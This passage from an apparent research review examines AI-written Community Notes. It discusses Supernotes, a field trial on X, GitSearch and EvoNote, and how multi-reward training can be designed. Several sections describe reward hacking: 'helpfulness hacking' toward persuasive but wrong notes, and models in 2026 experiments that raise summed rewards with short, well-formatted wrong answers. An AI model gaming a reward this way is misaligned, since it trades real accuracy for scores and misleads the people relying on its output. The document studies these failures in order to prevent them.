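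The choice of facts can itself be partisan. Suppose police in the same city recorded 250 violent offences ten years ago. A critic of the mayor would want the note to include the ten-year rise, and an ally would want only the latest 8%. Both figures are accurate, and raters who judge accuracy alone should accept both. The post claims that crime doubled "in a year", so the relevant figures are the two yearly ones. A claim that crime is "out of control" doesn't indicate which figures to use. For such posts, a platform could let each side nominate one fact and publish both if each side accepts the other's as true. The note would be longer, but neither side could control the selection.

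True claims can also mislead. If the city absorbed a suburb last year and its population grew by 8%, the number of offences per resident did not change, and a note that gives only the totals leaves the wrong impression. Full Fact relays the criticism that X's system concentrates on whether posts are true or false and so overlooks subtler misinformation and harm that depends on context. Voting on each claim separately could make this worse, since every claim would pass by itself. Raters would still need to judge the whole note and have a way to report a missing fact.

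Some facts divide people as much as conclusions do. Andreou and Sirivianos's second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions, suggests that official figures can do this. Attributing a figure to its source helps, because someone who thinks that the police hide crime can reject "there were 432 violent offences" and still accept "police recorded 432 violent offences". But a writer can attribute almost any claim to someone. If a party says that crime doubled, a rater who votes on literal truth should accept "the party says that crime doubled", whether or not crime did double. The designer therefore has to ask whether the source is good evidence for the point, as well as whether it made the statement.

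A factual style does not make a note correct either. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC video of a large crowd in Boston dated from 2017. The claim was specific, checkable, and free of opinion, but it was false. The video showed a protest from October of the year it was posted. The requirement for agreement between groups worked as intended, and X never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

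The main difficulty in avoiding vagueness this way is that agreed facts may not answer the question. Nearly everyone would accept the padded crime note's claim that the force has 14 stations. If 97% of each group accepted it, a system that ranks claims by agreement on their truth would put it first, ahead of the police figures, which only 79% of supporters accept. Some raters might call such a note unhelpful on the present rating form, but they couldn't do so on a form that asks only whether a statement is true.

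Separating facts from conclusions therefore removes one reason to write vaguely, because an unpopular conclusion no longer lowers the rating of a specific fact beside it. To reject empty notes, the designer also has to ask the rating question proposed earlier about each claim, and count only claims that every group considers both true and necessary for judging the post.

### When a note still needs a conclusion

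Readers cannot always infer the answer from the facts. Another draft on *AI Note Writer* responds to a post about regrowing human teeth. It reports that the current Japanese study is testing safety and dosage in 30 healthy adults, then adds that this is not evidence that teeth regrow in humans. Someone who knows how medical trials work could infer that from the description of the study, but many readers could not, and without the added explanation they might even think the study supports the post.

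The solution is to require the narrowest conclusion that answers the claim. "Not a doubling" and "not evidence that teeth regrow" both meet that standard. Both leave out whether the author lied and who is to blame for the situation. Raters can check whether such a conclusion follows from the stated facts, although some will probably judge the inference by whether they like the conclusion.

Three kinds of post call for this most clearly:

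- If a post makes a definite claim that the evidence refutes, the note should state that the claim is wrong. Otherwise, a writer can list related facts and avoid the one point that might lose votes.
- If the evidence needs specialist knowledge, the note should explain what it can and cannot establish.
- If a post encourages people to do something dangerous, the note should warn them plainly. Someone who is about to drink a bleach solution as medicine needs to read that it is poisonous, not a list of its ingredients.

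When the evidence is unsettled, the note should give the main findings on each side, because saying only that "experts disagree" tells readers as little as saying that "crime statistics are complex".

A post that only expresses an opinion usually needs no note. Raters marked notes by Li and Bakker's AI writer as "not needed" more often than notes by humans (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally, as in the R Street Institute's examples. If someone posts only "the mayor failed", a note with the police figures may be accurate, neutral and acceptable to both sides, but the post contains no claim about those figures to correct.

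## Language models that write for agreement

People who write notes learn slowly which notes pass, but a developer can optimise a language model for agreement directly. The developer predicts how opposed groups would rate each draft, then keeps or rewards the drafts with the highest predicted ratings. How strongly this favours bland text depends on the method. A prompt that asks for broad appeal favours it least. Selecting the best of 100 drafts favours it more, but every draft is still one the model could have written without selection. Training changes the model, and it can continue until the model's drafts exploit the predictor's weaknesses. Most systems so far rely on prompts or selection, so their results are a poor guide to what heavy training would do.

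### Statements on behalf of a group

This line of work began outside fact-checking. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, asked small groups of people in Britain to write their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model then drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. A second model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would like each draft. The system combined these predictions into a score for each draft and kept the highest-scoring one. One scoring formula the researchers tried counts only the least satisfied member, which is the same as lowest-group approval with each person treated as a separate group.

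In more than 70% of comparisons, participants preferred the selected statements to those of a model that was only prompted. In more than 65%, they preferred the selected statements to the best opinion written by a person. The selection was based on predicted approval and had no separate term for content.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, adds a round of criticism. Members of a group write their opinions, the system drafts statements, and a model predicts how each member would rank them. Members then criticize the draft that wins this simulated election, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select again. The criticism round works as a loose informativeness requirement, because a member can object that the statement leaves out the point that mattered.

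The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated them higher for clarity, informativeness and fairness. Critics still find the statements bland, and the critics could be right despite these ratings. The judges compared the machine's statements with those of mediators who also had to please everyone, so a statement could be more informative than the mediator's and still commit the group to very little.

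The measures from model training don't help much here because a statement of shared values contains few claims that anyone could check. A better test would be whether a reader can tell from the statement which policies the group would reject. "We would fund more patrols if officers record every stop" rules out much more than "We want police to have both support and oversight," which rules out almost nothing. Some members will probably refuse to sign the more specific statement.

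### Supernotes

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, carried this design over to Community Notes. On 91% of the posts for which contributors had proposed a note, no note had won enough support to appear. Some of those notes contained useful facts in a partisan tone, and others each held one part of the answer. A Supernote is a new note that a language model assembles from them, in four steps:

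1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini receives the post, a random selection of its unpublished notes and the tags that raters gave them. It writes a summary meant to replace all the notes. It does this 100 times with different selections.
2. A second prompt checks that each draft is neutral and free of opinion. Software rejects drafts longer than 280 characters, leaving links aside, and drafts with broken links or links that were not in the original notes.
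3. A simulated jury rates the remaining drafts.
4. The system keeps the draft with the highest agreement score.

The jurors are raters drawn at random from X's data, each represented by two numbers, their leniency and their viewpoint. A neural network trained on 2.1 million real ratings estimates how likely each juror is to call a draft helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software then draws one rating at random using those probabilities, and X's formula turns the jury's ratings into a note intercept. Always choosing the most likely rating would produce too many "helpful" ratings and inflate the scores. Drawing at random cut the average error in the predicted agreement score from 0.16 to 0.09.

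When De and colleagues tested the jury on older posts, it identified the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, about twice as often as chance. On posts with more than three notes, the figure fell to 49%.

The procedure does not count the facts in a draft. The drafts get their content from notes that people had already researched, and the model is prompted to include the main points, but a draft that left out a disputed fact would still pass every filter, and the jury might rate it higher. The filters reject only opinion and broken links, so they would also pass a vague sentence about the complexity of crime statistics. They do not check whether the sources support the text, which De and colleagues leave to future work.

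One published example shows how the system can win agreement by adding information. A post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of people if he won re-election. One note said that Biden had no power to do this and cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another predicted that he would not do it. A third reported his administration's plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The Supernote kept the ruling and the plan and dropped the prediction. The ruling addresses the post's claim. The detail about the plan is true and relevant, but it may mainly soften the correction for Biden's supporters.

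#### What readers made of them

Forty-two Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, each compared the Supernote with the best existing note on 12 posts, without knowing which was which. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On X's helpfulness scale from 0 to 1, they gave Supernotes an average of 0.76 and existing notes 0.58. Although Supernotes were selected for agreement, they did not seem emptier to these readers, who were more likely to agree that the Supernote addressed all the key claims in the post than that the existing note did. The Supernotes' lead was largest for context and sources.

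The experiment's design favoured the Supernotes in two ways. It included a post only if the simulated jury had scored the Supernote above 0.40 and above the existing note, and the existing note was always one that had not yet passed. When the researchers computed agreement scores from the participants' own ratings, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and existing notes 0.24, both below the threshold for publication.

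A second experiment tested how much the jury contributed. Twenty new participants compared the Supernote with a draft picked at random from the same 100, and chose the Supernote 61.5% of the time. When both drafts drew on the same original notes, the figure was 59.1%, with a margin of error extending down to 50%. So selection for agreement made a modest difference, and much of the Supernotes' appeal probably came from pooling several people's research. This is reassuring about selection from 100 drafts, but a model trained on the jury's scores could move much further from its original drafts.

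### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose exactly that kind of training. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The proposal, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, replaces those comparisons with the ratings of the whole Community Notes population. A reward model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the software would combine the predictions with X's formula:

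> reward = predicted note intercept

The paper warns of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. Stronger models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making the errors harder for raters to spot. If developers rewarded only the predicted intercept, the model would likely settle quickly on "a safe, bland optimum", according to the paper.

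As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest an extra reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research. Rewarding new styles would do little against vagueness, because a model can keep finding new ways to say that statistics are complicated. Rewarding new research is more promising because a new source may bring a new fact. But this reward needs a relevance check, or the model could earn it by adding an irrelevant fact, such as the date the police force was founded.

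People would still rate every note before X published it, so a bland draft could earn a high reward in training and then fail with real raters. The paper also suggests helping those raters with a debate between two language models, one attacking the note and the other defending it. In the paper's examples, the attacks point out misused sources, counter-evidence and faulty logic. A designer worried about vagueness could also tell the attacking model to name the fact that the note leaves out, which would help a hurried rater more than another tag on the form.

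#### Whether anyone has trained a model this way

No known published work has trained a note-writing model on predicted agreement between opposed groups. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" for a different method, in which the feedback consists of citations to scientific papers. A paper can collect many citations from a single school of thought, so citation counts do not measure agreement between opposed groups.

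X's collaborative notes, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, come closer in practice. When a contributor with a strong record flags a post, the software gathers the post, its comments and any existing notes, and a language model writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or score low on estimated accuracy, and the software tries up to ten times. Contributors then rate the note and can suggest changes in their own words, which the model uses to revise it.

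This feedback changes the note but not necessarily the model. Clubic's *Sur X, Grok s'invite dans les notes de la communauté* reports that Keith Coleman, who leads the product at X, speaks of continuous learning from users' feedback, but that is an aim, not a measured result. None of the gates checks whether the draft answers the post. The gate against unusual style also works against the variety that Li and colleagues want to reward. Suggestions are more useful here than tags because a contributor can write "give last year's figure as well", while the form offers only "missing key points".

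X has also released an open-source AI note writer, which Miller and colleagues say includes prompts and code for training models. The models they describe seem to save raters' time, for instance by picking notable posts and rejecting weak drafts. A developer could start from this code to build the fuller experiment.

### A field trial on X

Li and Bakker tested an AI note writer with X's real raters from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts. The analysis covers 108,169 ratings by 42,521 raters.

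The researchers did not train the writer on ratings. They aimed it at agreement only through prompts. The prompt for drafting asks for notes that people with different viewpoints would approve, and the prompt for research asks for sources from the left, centre and right. The work runs in stages:

- Grok-4-fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searches the web and X for evidence. It also looks at the post's author and the replies for signs that the post is a joke.
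- OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decides whether to write at all. It declined 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9% because the evidence was too thin.
- The same model writes a note of fewer than 280 characters that addresses the post's main claim and cites at least one page from the research.
- Software checks the links and the length, and X's claim-or-opinion model scores the draft.

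The informativeness requirement is therefore partly an instruction and partly a check on evidence. No step after drafting compares the note with its sources, and the claim-or-opinion score is the only automatic check related to whether the note answers the post.

#### Approval on both sides

On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, raters in every group approved of the AI notes more often.

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
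|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.3% | 68.1% | 20.5% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 88.2% | 76.8% | 8.9% | 18.4% |
| Right | 72.3% | 67.5% | 24.5% | 28.5% |

The AI writer's lead is smallest among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker also fitted a model to all the ratings that allows for differences between individual notes and raters. In this model, raters in the middle of the viewpoint axis score AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The lead shrinks towards both ends and disappears at a viewpoint of about +0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left. In a simpler version with three groups, right-leaning raters favour AI notes by only about 0.01. This weakens the result somewhat, because a note can't pass without support from the group that likes it least.

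The lead also varied by subject. It was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where there are many established sources, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

#### Publication

Although the AI notes had better ratings, X published only 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Raters also rejected 1.1% of the AI notes outright, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The average agreement scores were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.24.

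Timing explains much of the gap. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes were older than the AI note. The median AI note collected 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. X's formula penalizes large intercepts, which keeps a note's score near zero until it has enough ratings. Li and Bakker tried several ways to remove this disadvantage.

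| Notes compared | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Scores recomputed from people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. The bottom row is the fairest comparison of the notes themselves, since the same people judged both kinds. Its rates are low because few raters judged every note on a post. On those ratings, AI notes had slightly higher agreement scores, 0.21 versus 0.18.

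Other comparisons show a smaller gap. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining cases. When agreement scores were compared post by post, with each post weighted equally, the AI note scored higher 46.4% of the time. The trial supports the view that this AI writer's notes are about as acceptable to opposed groups as human notes, and perhaps slightly more so. It doesn't show that they are more likely to be published. The R Street Institute's platform-wide figures put AI notes well ahead on publication, but they compare writers who chose different posts.

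*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes a similar experience with an AI note writer for rumours about American elections. The bot's drafts pass through several models that check one another's work, and its creator approves each note herself. She still finds that accuracy and neutral wording do not guarantee publication.

#### What the tags reveal about content

Li and Bakker also compared the tags on AI and human notes attached to the same posts. Raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful gave the praise tags, and those who found it somewhat helpful or not helpful gave the critical ones.

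| Tag | AI notes | Human notes | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% | Yes |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% | Yes |
| Addresses the claim | 69.0% | 68.3% | No |
| Important context | 66.3% | 65.4% | No |
| Clear | 64.9% | 64.9% | No |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | Yes |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% | Yes |
| Missing key points | 38.4% | 39.0% | No |

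The AI writer does better than people on sourcing and tone, and about the same on the two tags closest to informativeness, "addresses the claim" and "missing key points". This is evidence against the fear that a model aimed at broad approval must write less informative notes than people do. But the AI notes' higher approval is also no reason to think they answer the post better.

The tie is hard to interpret because each percentage covers only the raters who liked the note. Suppose 80 of 100 raters like an AI note and 70 of 100 like a human one. At the rates in the table, about 55 raters would tick "addresses the claim" for the AI note and about 48 for the human note. The AI note would have convinced more people that it answers the post, even though the percentages are almost the same. But if raters tick "addresses the claim" mainly because they like a note, the percentages would tie whatever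 the notes contained.

AI notes averaged 35.8 words and human notes 26.9, yet critics tagged both as missing points equally often. The extra words may have been background irrelevant to the claim, or critics may have used the tag to express general dislike. The study did not have independent readers check whether each note contained the fact that answers the post, so its results do not distinguish between these explanations.

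Evidence other than the tags gives some support to the AI notes' lead on sources. AI notes cited Reuters nearly five times as often as human notes did (7.7% against 1.6%), while human notes linked more often to posts on X (18.7% against 4.2%). Media Bias/Fact Check rates the AI writer's sources higher for factual reporting, but it rates outlets rather than individual pages, and it covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links. Links to X are also not necessarily weak evidence, and human notes that included them tended to receive higher ratings.

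#### When the writer stayed silent

A language model that is allowed to skip posts doesn't need to write a vague note when it lacks evidence. Li and Bakker checked what happened to the posts their model skipped. X later published a human-written note on 7.8% of those the model had classed as harmless and 12.2% of those for which it had found too little evidence. So the model was sometimes wrong to skip a post, most visibly on sport, where people wrote notes on 94% of the posts it had skipped for lack of evidence.

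### Searching for what readers lack

*GitSearch* applies the informativeness requirement earlier, at the research stage. Before searching the web, a language model lists what a reader of the post would need to know but doesn't. It sorts these gaps into six types: unsupported claims, contradictions, vague references, missing context, sources that need checking and parts of the story that nobody has covered. For each gap, it writes a search query and scores the gap's importance. Unpublished notes on the post help identify gaps, because their disagreements show what remains unclear. The system then runs a single search to try to fill the most important gaps and writes up the findings as a short article. Finally, a model without web access condenses the article into a note, under instructions to use only facts and links from the article.

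For the crime post, the main gap would be the lack of evidence that crime doubled, and the query would be for the police figures for both years. A draft about 14 police stations would not fill any of the listed gaps. In one of the project's real examples, a post claimed that Democrats had voted for the government to publish sexual images of children. Contributors' notes contradicted one another, partly because the post did not name the law. The system identified the law as the Epstein Files Transparency Act, and found the record of the vote and the act's ban on releasing abuse material.

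The tests used 488 posts about American politics, each with a human note that X had published. Two evaluators with research experience each judged the notes on 50 of these posts, comparing the human note with three written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One summarised existing notes in the manner of Supernotes but without the simulated jury, one was based on an ordinary web search, and one came from GitSearch.

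| | Human note | Summary of notes | Ordinary search | GitSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the necessary context | 69% | 53% | 65% | 87% |
| Sources support the claims | 87% | 73% | 89% | 91% |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.36 | 3.14 | 3.44 | 3.87 |

The comparison with ordinary search is the most instructive because both systems had the same model and the same single search. Listing the gaps first raised the share of notes with the necessary context from 65% to 87%. The evaluators preferred GitSearch's note to the ordinary search's in 59% of pairs and to the published human note in 69%. GitSearch's notes were generally longer, but they still led in helpfulness after the researchers allowed for length.

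This is the strongest evidence here that a system can be designed to make notes more complete, but it doesn't show that opposed groups would agree on them. One side may object to the added context. Two evaluators cannot represent opposed groups, and no contributors on X rated the notes.

GitSearch also searched months after the events, when journalists had done much of the research. A language model gave higher helpfulness scores for posts from May 2025 (3.51) than for those from June to August (2.98 to 3.16), which suggests that GitSearch would do worse on breaking news. It did worst on vague references, where it first had to work out what a post was about.

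### Health-note agents that learn from earlier notes

False health claims tend to repeat a few errors, such as treating a correlation as a cause, so a system that writes notes on them can reuse lessons from earlier notes. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system, EvoNote, in *Better with Experience*. A language model selects claims that need checking, searches the web, opens pages and then either writes a note or abstains. Another model assesses the whole attempt on whether the note is understandable, explains what the claim means for people's health, helps them act safely and treats the evidence with suitable caution. EvoNote then turns that assessment into short written lessons.

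Each lesson states when it applies, what to do and at which stage. After mishandling a statistic, for example, the system might store the advice to check the original source and the denominator whenever a similar number appears. The system improves because the software gives the model relevant lessons, while the model itself stays the same. After 1,200 posts, it had stored 4,277 lessons. Some of the most common are about checking primary sources and telling readers what they can safely do next. A vague note could hardly follow the second kind, which calls for useful content.

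Fu and colleagues scored the notes with GPT-4.1, using the gates for relevance, correctness and helpfulness from CrowdNotes+. The model also compared each note with a human note on the same post, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Notes | Passed all gates | Win rate against human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 38.3% | – |
| CrowdNotes+ | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| EvoNote without memory | 71.8% | 84.3% |
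| EvoNote with a fixed memory | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| EvoNote | 81.2% | 89.6% |

The result in the last row is weaker evidence for EvoNote than it looks, because X's raters had rejected half of the human notes, so many of the wins were against weak notes. The reported results still favour EvoNote in the fairer comparison, where both notes had passed all the gates. However, the judge compares notes on the same four qualities that EvoNote's own feedback rewards, so the system was in effect tuned to the judge's criteria. In a blind check, the judge's overall preference matched that of a human majority in 91% of cases, which makes the judge more credible but does not remove the overlap in criteria.

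The memory does seem to carry real lessons. It raised EvoNote's win rate by four to five points on posts that had a similar earlier case, and left it unchanged on the 38 posts that had none.

EvoNote shows how to teach a system about content, but it does not test agreement, because no opposed groups took part in the training loop or the scoring. A developer could feed the system real ratings from both sides. An auditor could then read the stored lessons, which are in plain language, unlike changes to a trained model's internal weights. If the system began to record advice such as "leave out the official figure", the auditor would see the drift towards vagueness long before it showed in the scores.

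### Tests of political even-handedness

Companies that make chatbots face a related problem, because a model can most easily treat two political sides equally by telling neither side anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias that try to detect this, with language models as graders instead of voters from each side.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests Claude with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing political sides, so one might ask for the case for Democratic health policy and the other for the case for Republican health policy. A grader judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. It also records how often Claude refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing views through caveats or expressions of uncertainty.

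| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3% |

These two models from 2025 are almost equally balanced, but one qualifies its answers far more often, a difference the first column alone does not show. The extra qualifications are not necessarily a fault, because a simple rate counts both "Critics point out that waiting times rose by a fifth", which acknowledges the other side and informs the reader, and "others may disagree", which only acknowledges the other side.

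OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily slanted. Its grader checks for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of an issue, inflaming the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Because an unjustified refusal counts as a fault, a model cannot earn a perfect score by declining everything. It could still score well with an answer that politely mentions both sides but gives no facts about either, because the grader does not count lack of substance as a fault.

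Both are evaluations of a finished model. Anthropic separately describes training that rewards answers for fitting a list of character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Rewarding this trait resembles rewarding cross-group agreement, and a vague answer easily fits the trait. Developers can use the counts of refusals and caveats to check whether training has made the model vague, provided they keep those counts out of the reward. A model rewarded for using fewer caveats might learn to be vague in wording that the grader doesn't recognise as a caveat.

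## Combining the requirements and checking the result

A claim count, a source check or an extra rater question gives the designer a second measure in addition to the agreement score. The designer must then decide how much a good result on one can make up for a poor result on the other. That decision determines which note readers see and, if a language model writes the notes, what it learns to write.

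### Scoring rules on the crime notes

The table shows several ways to combine the agreement and content scores of the four crime notes. Agreement is the note intercept. Content is F1@5, which is high only if a note makes about five claims and most of them have support. The bottom row shows the padded note after a relevance check removed its claims about the police force.

| Note | Agreement | Content | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% on content | Product |
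|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Specific | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Accurate but one-sided | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Padded | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Padded, relevant claims only | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The vague note ranks first if notes are ranked by agreement alone. Suppose the designer adopts X's raised threshold and requires an agreement score of at least 0.50 for any note with a content score below 0.5. The vague note still passes, with an agreement score of 0.52. The rule does stop the padded note once the relevance check has lowered its content score, so it is somewhat useful against empty notes with moderate agreement scores.

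A content-score threshold of 0.5 removes the vague note, however popular it is. The padded note then leads with 0.45 to the specific note's 0.42, until the relevance check removes the padded note too. The one-sided note fails on agreement, so only the specific note remains.

With K = 5, this gate in effect requires a note to contain two relevant facts. It therefore blocks notes that are complete with only one, unless the designer sets K to suit the post.

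An average with equal weights also picks the specific note. With 80% of the weight on content, however, the one-sided note wins by 0.83 to 0.81 because its perfect content score makes up for its failure on agreement. This defeats the purpose of the system, since one camp rejects that note. On these scores, the specific note wins as long as content has between about 21% and 75% of the weight. A designer can't know that range in advance, and it would be different for other notes.

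Multiplying the agreement and content scores selects the specific note without requiring a weight, because a low value of either score lowers the result. But a note with an agreement score of 0.39 and a full content score would beat the specific note, even though it misses the threshold for publication. X's agreement scores can also be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a higher content score lowers the result, so a note with a negative score would rank higher with less content. Setting negative agreement scores to zero fixes the second problem.

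Two gates are the safest choice for deciding which notes to publish. The decision is a yes or no about text that the public will read, and a high score on one requirement shouldn't make up for failing the other, whether the note is well liked but empty or a well-researched attack. The product of the two scores can then rank the notes that pass. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first. Software can test the link and its relevance on submission, raters can then supply the agreement score, and the more laborious claim check can wait until a note is close to publication.

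Meta began with X's open-source algorithm and now combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus" into one "Helpful Consensus" score, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). The helpfulness measure counts "helpful" ratings, so it is another measure of raters' opinions and adds no independent information about a note's content.

### Experiments with combined rewards

The trade-offs matter more in training, because a model will learn the easiest way to raise its reward. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare sums, products, gates and constraints. Almost all train models on mathematics, and the side reward is usually for short or well-formatted answers instead of agreement. The cases are analogous because a bare guess easily earns a reward for brevity, much as a vague note easily earns approval.

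#### Sums

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model equally for correct answers, the right format and limited length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to give short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong.

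They ran a similar test on answers with citations, which is closer to note writing. With fixed equal weights, citation scores rose on both sets of questions. Correctness rose from 52.10 to 58.75 on one set but fell from 22.17 to 18.00 on ELI5, whose open questions call for explanations. A note writer rewarded for both good citations and good content could show the same imbalance.

Their remedy changes the weights during training, adding weight to any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. On three mathematics tests, one model's average accuracy was 60.72 with this method and 37.53 with fixed weights. But the fixed weights produced near-perfect format and length, so the average of accuracy, format and length was higher with them, at 75.35 against 66.75. A developer who checked only that average would have chosen the less accurate model.

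Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why sums go wrong when one reward is easier to earn. Imagine that a model can write in a safe style, which always earns the easy reward, or an ambitious style, which aims at the hard one. In either style, an answer has a probability η of earning both rewards. When an ambitious answer doesn't earn both, it earns the hard reward with probability ρ and otherwise nothing. If each reward is worth one point, then

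> average lead of the safe style = (1 − η) × (1 − ρ)

The lead is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. The researchers prove that, in this simplified setting, training ends with the safe style wherever it starts. In one simulation, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the ambitious style gained ground at first and lost it only later, so a developer who checked results early would have seen an improvement.

Their solution is to give the side reward only when the main one is satisfied. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and a reward for brevity, the model trained with this gated reward scored 0.581 on a measure that allows four attempts at each problem, while one trained on the sum of the two rewards scored 0.220. The gated model's answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was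 safe for one model size failed for another.

The designer of such a gate must decide which reward comes first. The researchers train the model briefly on each reward separately and choose the one that changes its behaviour least, on the theory that a reward with an easy shortcut changes it a lot. In their tests, this method always picked correctness. The choice is harder for notes, because a draft can easily earn the agreement reward by being vague or the content reward by being padded. Using either reward alone as the gate would leave one of these shortcuts open, so it seems better to require both.

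#### Products and gates

A product requires both without a fixed cut-off. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared subtracting a penalty for length with multiplying the task score by

> 1 / (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With subtraction, answers shrank quickly and the task score suffered at every penalty weight they tried. With multiplication, a short answer that fails the task earns nothing for being short. On a set of competition problems the model trained with the product scored 44.0, compared with 41.0 for ordinary training, and used about a third less text.

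*SAIL-RL* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a model that answers questions about images, with separate rewards for deciding whether to reason at length, for the reasoning and for the answer. Multiplying these rewards gave better results than adding them on all three tests, including 49.4 against 46.1 on a set of visual mathematics problems. When the rewards were added, the model could make up for poor reasoning by getting the final answer right.

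The evidence on hard gates is mixed. In *H²R* (2026), a model earned credit for its reasoning steps only if its final answer was correct. Accuracy was 45.65% with this hard gate, 41.30% with a softer one and 39.13% with none. The percentages fit a test of 46 problems, in which case the model would have solved two more problems with the hard gate than with the softer one. But Li, Lou and their co-authors argue that gates designed for right-or-wrong answers do not work when the main reward is a matter of degree. The two positions are compatible, because a mathematical answer is either correct or not, while agreement and content both come in degrees.

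A more basic problem with a hard gate in training is that if every draft in a group fails, all the drafts earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group, as happens with groups that contain only refusals. If 2% of a new model's drafts pass both gates and each group has eight drafts, 85% of the groups contain no passing draft. At a pass rate of 10%, 43% still contain none.

Softer gates keep some signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of one training project, recommends multiplying the side reward by f × σ(f), where f is the score for correctness and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If f scores content instead of correctness, the vague crime note keeps 19% of its agreement score and the specific note keeps 65%. Their side rewards are about 0.10 and 0.27, so the specific note earns more, as it should, and a slightly fuller draft always earns slightly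 more. The account warns that even this gate gives a model nothing to learn from if correctness is close to zero everywhere. Some of the project's comparisons were incomplete, including one that ran out of memory.

*CONCUR* (2026) instead caps the side reward at the main score whenever the main score is below one half. The vague note's agreement score of 0.52 would then count as only 0.33, its content score, while the specific note would keep its full agreement score of 0.42.

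#### Constraints

A designer can also maximise one reward subject to a minimum for the other. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. After each batch of answers, the software compares the average of the constrained reward with its target and adjusts that reward's weight:

> new weight = the larger of 0 and (old weight + step size × (target − batch average))

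The weight grows while the average is below target and shrinks once it is above. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess a weight, but the constraint applies only to the average, so individual texts can still fall below the target. For example, if the target for content is 0.5, a batch meets it when 70% of the notes are vague and score 0.33 and the other 30% are specific and score 0.91.

The same limit applies when a system chooses among finished drafts, as Supernotes do. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) estimates a weight from a small calibration set and uses it to rank a model's drafts. The model needs no further training, but this method also controls an average. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to what notes need. It points out that several mildly good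 scores can hide an unacceptably low one, and proposes a minimum desirable level for each reward.

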